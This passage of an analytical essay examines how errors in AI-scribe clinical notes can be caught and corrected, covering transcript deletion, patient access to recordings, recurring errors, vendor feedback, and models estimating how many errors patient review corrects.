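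A transcript could help patients check a note, but it may be deleted before they can read the note. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a prostate cancer support group's summary of an article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most US institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, and that many never receive the audio from the scribe company. Institutions rarely publish their policies, and Goodman and Morgan base their estimate on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks.

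The main reason for deleting transcripts is fear of malpractice suits, in which a patient's lawyer could demand them. Destroying the transcript once the doctor has finished editing removes it before most lawyers would file a case, but it also removes evidence that could help the doctor. If patients increasingly make their own recordings, as Goodman and Morgan expect, a clinic that has deleted its transcript will have nothing to compare with theirs.

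According to Abridge's help page *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment*, each organisation that uses the scribe sets its own retention period for recordings, and nobody can delete a recorded visit before that period ends. A clinic could set the period at 90 days or more, which would cover the longest wait for an answer to a formal amendment request. The amendment rule doesn't require the clinic to keep a recording while a dispute is open, so a patient who disputes a line in the note should ask in her first message that the clinic check the recording and keep it.

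Patients have a harder time getting a copy of the recording themselves. UCSF Health refuses to give them one because it considers the recording a temporary aid, not part of the official record. iScribe, another scribe company, releases the audio and transcript only to contacts the clinic has chosen in advance, so patients can't request them from the company.

A court has supported a clinic that refused to give a patient its AI scribe's recording of her appointment. *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (Henry) reports that Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth appointment at the Vancouver Clinic in Washington State in spring 2026, and that the doctor withdrew from her care at the end of it. Raphael asked a trial court to order the clinic to give her the recording. On 7 August, the judge ruled that a recording that helps doctors prepare the written record serves an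 "administrative purpose", which Washington law exempts from patients' right to see their health information.

The American Medical Association, for which Henry writes, supported the clinic in a brief with two state organisations. They compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes, and argued that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgement. That argument is weaker when a patient disputes a sentence the software invented. If the doctor overlooked the cocaine line, he exercised no judgement about it, and the recording may be the only evidence of that. Raphael's case, as Henry describes it, wasn't about an error in the note. The ruling also interprets a state law and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, so it remains unsettled whether a recording can belong to HIPAA's designated record set.

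IPCSG recommends that patients ask their doctor for permission to record their own visits. However, UCSF Health generally doesn't allow private recordings, citing California privacy law. Patients there can agree to have a visit recorded, but they aren't allowed to have that recording.

Goodman and Morgan suggest several ways to preserve transcripts, but not all would help with an individual dispute. If a clinic permanently removed names and other identifying details, researchers could use the transcripts to measure errors, but nobody could find the one from a particular patient's visit. Transcripts kept strictly for quality improvement might be shielded from lawyers and perhaps from patients. The patient would benefit most from the new laws they propose to protect identifiable transcripts from use in malpractice suits, since clinics would then have less reason to delete them. Such laws would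 also have to let clinics use the transcripts to correct notes.

Without a recording, the doctor is in a weaker position to judge a correction than he was before AI scribes. A doctor who typed a note himself could assume that he had a reason for each line. With an AI draft, he can't tell whether a line he doesn't remember came from the patient or from the software. If there is no other evidence, a fair approach would be to believe the patient about facts of her own life and record that the source of the original statement is unknown.

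### Whether the error returns

An AI scribe that draws on the existing record could repeat an error in the next note even after the clinic has corrected it. How often this happens is unknown, but it probably depends on where the error was and how the clinic made the correction.

An addendum may not be enough to correct an error. HIPAA allows a clinic to attach an amendment through a link, and an AI scribe might read the note without the linked text. Even if it reads both, it could get the correction wrong, because an addendum corrects a false statement by denying it, and these products sometimes drop a "not" or a "null."

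The cocaine line may also have been copied from the note into a separate field for drug and alcohol use, which a correction to the note wouldn't change. The doctor should also correct that field and any list of diagnoses that now includes drug use. The patient should check her next note for the same claim. If it is back, she can point to the earlier correction, which should make her second report easier to settle than the first.

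Errors can also persist in the scribe's own system. According to Abridge's help page, if a doctor records a visit under the wrong patient's appointment, the company can't move the recording. The doctor has to copy the text into the correct patient's chart by hand, and the recording stays with the wrong appointment until the retention period ends. If the clinic later checks that recording to settle a dispute, it could find a conversation with a different patient.

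### Whether the scribe's maker finds out

Correcting one patient's note doesn't stop the software from making the same mistake in another's. The company needs a report of the error to prevent that, and patients usually have no direct way to send one. Twofold, a scribe company, asks clinicians to press a thumbs-down or report button when they find an error, which gives it an example of a wrong output that it can use to improve the model. A patient's report goes to the clinic and reaches the company only if someone there passes it on.

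A doctor has little reason to tell the scribe company about an error that a patient reports. By then he has signed the note, and he corrects it in the medical record, not in the scribe app. The company may be able to see how clinicians edit its drafts, as the vendor in the UC Davis pilot could, but those edits show only the errors that clinicians caught. Patients report the ones that clinicians missed, so a company that relies on edits will underestimate how often its product misleads doctors.

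HIPAA provides only a partial remedy. When a clinic amends a record, it must inform others who may rely on the false information to the patient's detriment, including its "business associates", companies that handle patient information on its behalf. A scribe company that holds the false line about cocaine use and drafts new notes from old ones might qualify. But the notice would be about one patient's data, and the company could correct that data without investigating why its software made the error.

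Gulf Today's *At some doctors offices AI is listening in exam room* (2025) reports that medical ethicists warn that the US Food and Drug Administration leaves the health care AI market largely unregulated. IPCSG adds that AI scribes don't need the agency's oversight, which is one reason hospitals could adopt them without rigorous independent tests. A company that receives few complaints can therefore believe that its product rarely invents anything, and buyers have no official count of such errors to compare with its claims.

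Many patients want to know that an error they report won't happen to someone else. In the survey by Gleason and colleagues, fewer than one in five people who had experienced a diagnostic problem were told what the clinic was doing to prevent another. If an AI scribe makes an error, the clinic could send the scribe's maker the wrong sentence, the correct version and the date of the visit, with the patient's permission if the report would identify them. It would have to send this before the recording is deleted, because without it the company may be unable to tell whether its software misheard a word, confused two speakers or made up the line.

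## How many errors patient review can catch

For a patient's reading to remove an error from her record, four things have to happen in turn. She reads the note, she recognises the error, she reports it, and the clinic changes the record. Multiplying the four rates gives the share of residual errors that patient review corrects:

share corrected = reading rate × recognition rate × reporting rate × correction rate

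Each rate applies only to errors that reached that step. The reporting rate, for instance, is the share of recognised errors that patients report, so errors in notes that patients never opened don't lower it.

Suppose a health system has 1,000 signed notes, each with one serious error. The table shows what happens to these errors in a low case and a high case. The numbers in brackets are the errors still on track to be corrected.

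| Step | Low case | High case | Basis for the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reads the note | 40% (400) | 70% (700) | Low: close to a measured 44%. High: assumption |
| Patient recognises the error | 50% (200) | 70% (490) | Both assumptions |
| Patient reports it | 50% (100) | 80% (392) | Low: close to a measured 55%. High: assumption |
| Clinic changes the record | 60% (60) | 67% (263) | Within the measured range of 55% to 67% |

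Patient review therefore corrects 60 of the 1,000 errors in the low case and about 260 in the high case, leaving most of them in the record either way.

All the measured rates come from notes that clinicians wrote without AI, and none exactly matches the step it is used for. The 44% is the share of patients in the Boston "My Feedback" pilot who read their notes. The share of all notes that patients read was probably lower, because a patient who opened one note out of five may count as a reader and everyone in the pilot had portal access. But portal use has grown since the pilot ended in 2015. The 55% comes from survey respondents who had found a mistake they thought was serious.

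The correction rates count changes to care that left the note unchanged, which inflates them. The total number of reports also includes mistaken ones that the clinic rightly left alone, and this lowers the correction rate for real errors.

### The step that limits the result

In the low case, the largest loss comes from the 600 of 1,000 notes that patients never open. If patients read every note and nothing else changed, clinics would correct 150 errors. Changing only one of the later steps would help less. The total would be 120 if patients recognized every error in the notes they read, 120 if they reported every error they recognized, and 100 if clinics fixed every reported error.

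In the high case, the clinic's response matters most. Correcting every reported error would raise the total from 263 to 392, slightly more than the 375 expected if every patient read their notes. A health system that persuades many more patients to read and report will therefore lose much of the benefit if its staff handle reports no better than before.

*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) also argues that a clinician's signature and posting the note on a portal do little for accuracy unless patients have an enforceable way to challenge mistakes. Its evidence is 484 comments from clinician forums on Reddit, which can show what clinicians worry about but not how often corrections fail.

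The limiting step also depends on the kind of error. If patients recognise 90% of false statements about drug use and the other rates stay as in the low case, there are 108 corrections per 1,000. If they recognise 10% of missing advice, there are 12, and there would be only 30 even if every patient read their notes. These recognition rates are guesses, but they show why one average for all errors can mislead, because a clinic could correct most of the false statements about drug use in its notes but hardly any of the missing advice.

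Raising the reading rate may also lead to fewer corrections than the formula predicts. Suppose a campaign raises the rate from 40% to 70%, but the new readers recognise only 30% of the errors in their notes because they have less experience of medical notes. Patients would then recognise 290 errors instead of 350, and clinics would correct 87 instead of 105.

### False alarms and late corrections

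The example leaves out accurate notes, which patients sometimes report by mistake. Suppose the 1,000 faulty notes are among 10,000, and that 2% of patients who read an accurate note wrongly believe it contains a serious mistake. At the low case's rates, patients would read 3,600 accurate notes and send 36 mistaken reports alongside the 100 justified ones. If the 2% were 5%, they would send 90 mistaken reports, nearly as many as justified ones. Nobody has measured this rate for AI-drafted notes.

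Staff have to investigate every report before they know whether it identifies a real error. A false alarm can also damage the record if a busy clinician accepts it and, for example, deletes a correct diagnosis that the patient disputes. Some reports that are wrong about the note may still be useful. In Uppsala, patients' comments about inaccuracies overlapped with 245 comments that described errors in the care itself, according to Hagström and colleagues.

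A late correction is less useful than an early one, because other clinicians may already have relied on the note. Suppose the chance that another clinician uses a note is 1% on any given day. If clinics make the low case's 60 corrections after a week, about 56 come before another clinician has used the note. After 60 days, the normal limit for answering a formal HIPAA request, only about 33 do. The real chance must vary a great deal. A patient about to have surgery has much less time to get an error corrected than one who sees the same family doctor once a year.

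### What the number of reports can show

The Boston pilot allows a rough comparison with the calculation. *The OpenNotes Patient Feedback Tool*, a research poster by Gerard, Walker and colleagues (2017), reports 10,039 visits by portal users to the 41 participating clinicians. Patients raised a potential safety concern after about 0.6% of these visits, or roughly 60 times.

In the low case, patients would submit 60 reports if about 600 of the notes, or 6%, had a serious error. They would submit the same number if 1,200 notes had one and patients recognised only a quarter of them. A small number of reports can therefore mean either that errors are rare or that patients miss most of them.

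A change in the number of reports is hard to interpret too. The number of comments shared with clinicians in Uppsala peaked at 336 in 2020. This could mean notes got worse that year, or just that more people were using the portal.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Combining patients' reports with an audit can give an estimate of the total. Reviewers check a set of signed notes against the recordings, and patients report errors in the same notes without seeing the audit. Suppose the audit finds 60 errors, the patients find 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The patients found 12 of the auditors' 60 errors, or 20%. If they found the same share of all errors, their 30 are 20% of the total, which is therefore 150:

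60 × 30 / 12 = 150

The two lists contain 78 different errors, so about 72 are on neither. This method, called capture-recapture, is common in epidemiology. *An option for measuring maternal mortality in developing countries*, for example, uses the same formula to estimate deaths from the reports of two networks of village informants.

The estimate is rough because so few errors appear on both lists. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a version of the formula that reduces the bias in small samples, along with a 95% confidence interval. For this example, the estimate is 144 and the interval is about 93 to 196. If the clinic repeated the exercise a year later and got 120, it couldn't conclude that its notes had improved.

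The calculation also depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that patients are as likely to find an error the auditors missed as one the auditors caught. Patients found 18 errors that the auditors missed. If these are 20% of all the errors the auditors missed, the auditors missed 90 and caught 60, for a total of 150. If patients find only 10% of the errors that auditors miss, the auditors missed 180 and the total is 240.

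The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because a wrong drug name is easier for both patients and auditors to notice than a missing symptom. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither group can see. But it could instead be too high, because auditors who compare the note with a recording will miss an interpreter's mistake that the patient may recognise immediately. If patients found 40% of the errors that auditors missed, the total would be only 105.

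Estimating false statements and omissions separately would reduce the problem, since the errors in each group would be more alike. It wouldn't help with omissions that neither patients nor auditors can detect.

False alarms inflate the estimate. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, when only one of two sources contains false cases, the estimate equals the true total divided by the share of that source's cases that are real. If ten of the patients' 30 reports were mistaken, two thirds would be real, and the true total would be 100 instead of the estimated 150. Someone therefore has to check the patients' reports before using the formula.

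*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that combined two databases, lists further conditions that apply here. Both sources must define a case the same way, so patients and auditors need a shared definition of an error. The researchers must match the lists correctly, which is difficult if a patient writes "the tablets are wrong" and an auditor has recorded two medication errors in that note. The set of errors must also stay the same, so the auditors should work from the note as the clinician first signed it, before any corrections made at a patient's request.

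The audit would have to be large unless the clinic actively asked patients for reports. Taylor and colleagues had ratings for 356 drafts. At the Boston rate of 0.6 concerns per 100 visits, patients would raise about two concerns across that many notes, far too few to compare. Collecting 30 concerns would take an audit of about 5,000 notes. In London, privacy rules kept Freise and colleagues from learning the actual error rate in the records, so they couldn't tell what share of errors patients had found.

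Such a comparison would also help a clinic estimate the recognition rate, which is only an assumption in the table. Suppose patients reported 20% of all errors, and the clinic knew that 70% of patients had read their notes. If half of those who recognised an error reported it, the recognition rate would be about 57%.

### Inviting patients to check

A search found trial evidence for only one of the ways to catch more errors, asking patients to check, and only for medication lists. *Effects of an online personal health record on medication accuracy and safety* (Schnipper, Gandhi and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in 11 primary care practices between 2005 and 2007. Some practices received an online tool that prompted patients to review their recorded medicines and flag differences before a visit. The doctor could then quickly update the list during the appointment.

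Three weeks after the visit, the researchers telephoned 267 patients who had used the tool and 274 similar patients from the other practices. Two doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in compared the medicines the patient reported taking with those listed in the record. On average, 42% of each patient's medicines had an unexplained discrepancy in the group that used the tool, compared with 51% in the other group. Discrepancies that could cause severe harm averaged 0.03 per patient in the group that used the tool and 0.08 in the other group.

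This is encouraging, particularly for severe errors, but the researchers compared only participants. About 3% of patients in eligible practices joined the main trial (3,979 of 121,046). People who agree to review their medicines may also keep better track of them than other patients do. Even a motivated patient's check can leave much uncorrected, as the 42% shows.

*The Use and Effects of Electronic Health Tools for Patient Self-Monitoring*, a systematic review, identified three randomised trials that looked at medication discrepancies or recommended changes to drug treatment, and only Schnipper's showed an improvement in discrepancies. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting* tested software for checking medication lists in six clinics. A pharmacist found no discrepancies in the lists of 7.5% of patients at clinics with the software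 and 7.6% at clinics without it.

Inviting patients to review their visit notes could work better or worse than inviting them to review their medication lists. A medication list is short and patients can compare it with the boxes at home, while a visit note is longer and checking it depends more on memory. Asking patients to check specific items, such as allergies, medicines and family history, would probably work better than just asking them to read the note.

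### Showing the draft before signature

Reading the note, reporting errors and correcting them are all easier if the patient sees the draft before she leaves the room. She can tell the doctor, who can change the text before anyone copies it.

Andrews (2026), in *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist*, describes a 30-minute check-up at a practice in Pennsylvania. At the end, Dr. Dina Capalongo showed her patient, Jeannine Urban, the AI summary, which covered Urban's history, the examination and the plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. Urban thought it was very thorough, and the article mentions no errors. A search found no trial of showing patients their AI summaries in this way, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

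Capalongo also describes her examination aloud so that the scribe can record it. A patient who hears what the doctor is checking has a better chance of noticing if the note describes an examination that never happened. But during intimate examinations, doctors such as Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a surgeon in Minnesota, sometimes hold back findings that would frighten or embarrass the patient and add them to the note later. The patient wouldn't see those additions before leaving.

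The main drawback is the time it takes. Three minutes per patient would add more than an hour to a day of 26 appointments, a large part of the time the scribe is supposed to save. Patients may also feel pressure to approve a draft while the doctor waits, and a quick look is more likely to catch a false statement than an omission. A shorter review might cover only the medicines, allergies and plan, with the patient reading the rest at home.

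### Report buttons, plain language and AI assistants

A report button beside each line would mostly affect the reporting rate. Patients would no longer have to work out whom to contact, the barrier they named most often in Lam's survey, and the clinic would receive the exact sentence in dispute. If the button raised reporting from 50% to 80%, corrections in the low case would rise from 60 to 96. No trial has shown such an increase. Only one in 12 readers used the Boston form, though many of the others may have seen nothing to report.

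Patients couldn't use a button beside a line to report an omission, so the page would also need a way to say that something is missing. The clinic would have to assign a named person to answer patients' reports, or the button could give patients the same false impression of dialogue as Uppsala's comment function.

Plain-language versions are meant to help patients recognise errors they would otherwise miss. According to OpenNotes, 96% of the patients who sent feedback in the Boston pilot said they understood the note, but patients who didn't understand theirs may not have sent any. A plain version might let more of them see that "CN II–XII intact" refers to an examination they never had.

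But if an AI model writes the plain-language version of the note, it can introduce new errors or hide existing ones. The patient might approve a summary that leaves out a false line, while that line stays in the note other doctors read. She might also report an error that exists only in the summary. Explaining each difficult term beside the original sentence would be safer, because she would still be checking the note itself.

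A patient's own AI assistant could compare documents more thoroughly than most people would. It could notice that a pathology report and a visit note give different numbers of lymph nodes, or that an allergy in an old record is missing from the new one. But it wasn't at the visit, so it can't tell which document is right, and it would miss a false allergy that every document repeats.

An assistant would be most useful if it asked questions, ideally before the patient reads the note, so that she can't take her answers from the text. A patient asked "Have you ever had a reaction to aspirin?" only has to recognize the event, while one invited to find mistakes has to decide what to look for. But an assistant that flagged every inconsistency could send clinics many trivial reports, and staff might start to ignore them. A search found no trial of assistants for this purpose.

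### Who does the work

All these measures ask patients to do safety work without pay. If patients spend five minutes on each note they read, the low case with 1,000 serious errors in 10,000 notes takes about 333 hours of their time, or more than five and a half hours for each correction. The extra burden is smaller than this because many would have read their notes anyway, but it remains a burden for someone with several illnesses and a note to check every week.

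Clinicians are paid to check the notes, and they remain responsible for them. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents on AI scribes, direct guidance agrees most clearly on verification by the clinician. One Australian document requires clinicians to confirm that the captured information is true, accurate and complete. A clinic that relied on patients to complete this check would be giving them a duty they never accepted.

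Patient review could also make the record worse if doctors checked less carefully because they expected patients to catch mistakes. In the low case, patient review removes 6% of the errors doctors miss, and missing 64 more for every 1,000 they miss now would cancel that benefit. In the high case, it would take about 360 more.

Patient review also protects some people much better than others, because differences at each step multiply. Suppose that the reading, recognition and reporting rates are all 60% in one group of patients, and 30%, 40% and 40% in another. If clinics corrected 60% of reported errors in both groups, they would correct about 130 errors per 1,000 in the first group and 29 in the second. No rate differs by more than a factor of two, but the number of corrected errors differs by a factor of more than four. These rates are invented, though surveys of clinician-written notes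 suggest differences in this direction for patients with less education. *Do patient engagement interventions work for all patients?*, a review of ways to involve patients in safety, also links use of the Boston form to education and comfort with technology.

AI scribes may make more mistakes for some of the same people. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, cites research showing that speech recognition is less accurate for people with non-standard accents and for some racial groups. Speech recognition is only the first stage of an AI scribe, and its mistakes may not reach the final note. None of the six evaluations of scribes in ordinary practice that Ekstrom examined reported results by patients' language or demographic group.

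In a comment collected by Atiku and Olakotan, a patient with an accent wrote that the AI misinterpreted about half of what they said. The patient had been in hospital with a widespread shingles infection, and the note discussed HIV and how they might have caught it. "No one bothered to correct it," the patient wrote. The account is anonymous and unverified, but if accurate, recognising the error was not enough to get it corrected.

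The best reply to the objection about burden is that patients know things nobody else can check. An auditor with a perfect recording can tell whether a patient said she takes a drug, but not whether she actually takes it. If an interpreter mistranslated her answer, the transcript and the note may agree and both be wrong. Paying more staff to review notes wouldn't replace her knowledge.

Many patients also want to be asked to check their notes. In the Boston pilot, 98.5% of those who used the form called it somewhat or very valuable, although people who disliked the idea were unlikely to fill it in. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* describes a survey at an academic medical centre before it introduced an AI scribe. Accuracy was the most common worry, raised in 39% of 1,330 comments about concerns. One respondent who hoped the software would help wrote that they often found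 errors in their visit summaries.

This reply justifies asking patients, but not leaving the whole task to them. A clinic could telephone a random sample of patients, with an interpreter where necessary, and go through the medicines, allergies, history and plan in their latest notes. The calls would reach people who never log in, and would take each patient a few minutes at most. If 500 calls covered 50 notes with a serious error and patients recognised half of the errors, the clinic would learn of 25. At the Boston rate, patients would report about three concerns from 500 visits. The clinic could also compare the 25 with an audit of the same notes, and estimate separately how many errors remain for patients who speak another language at home.
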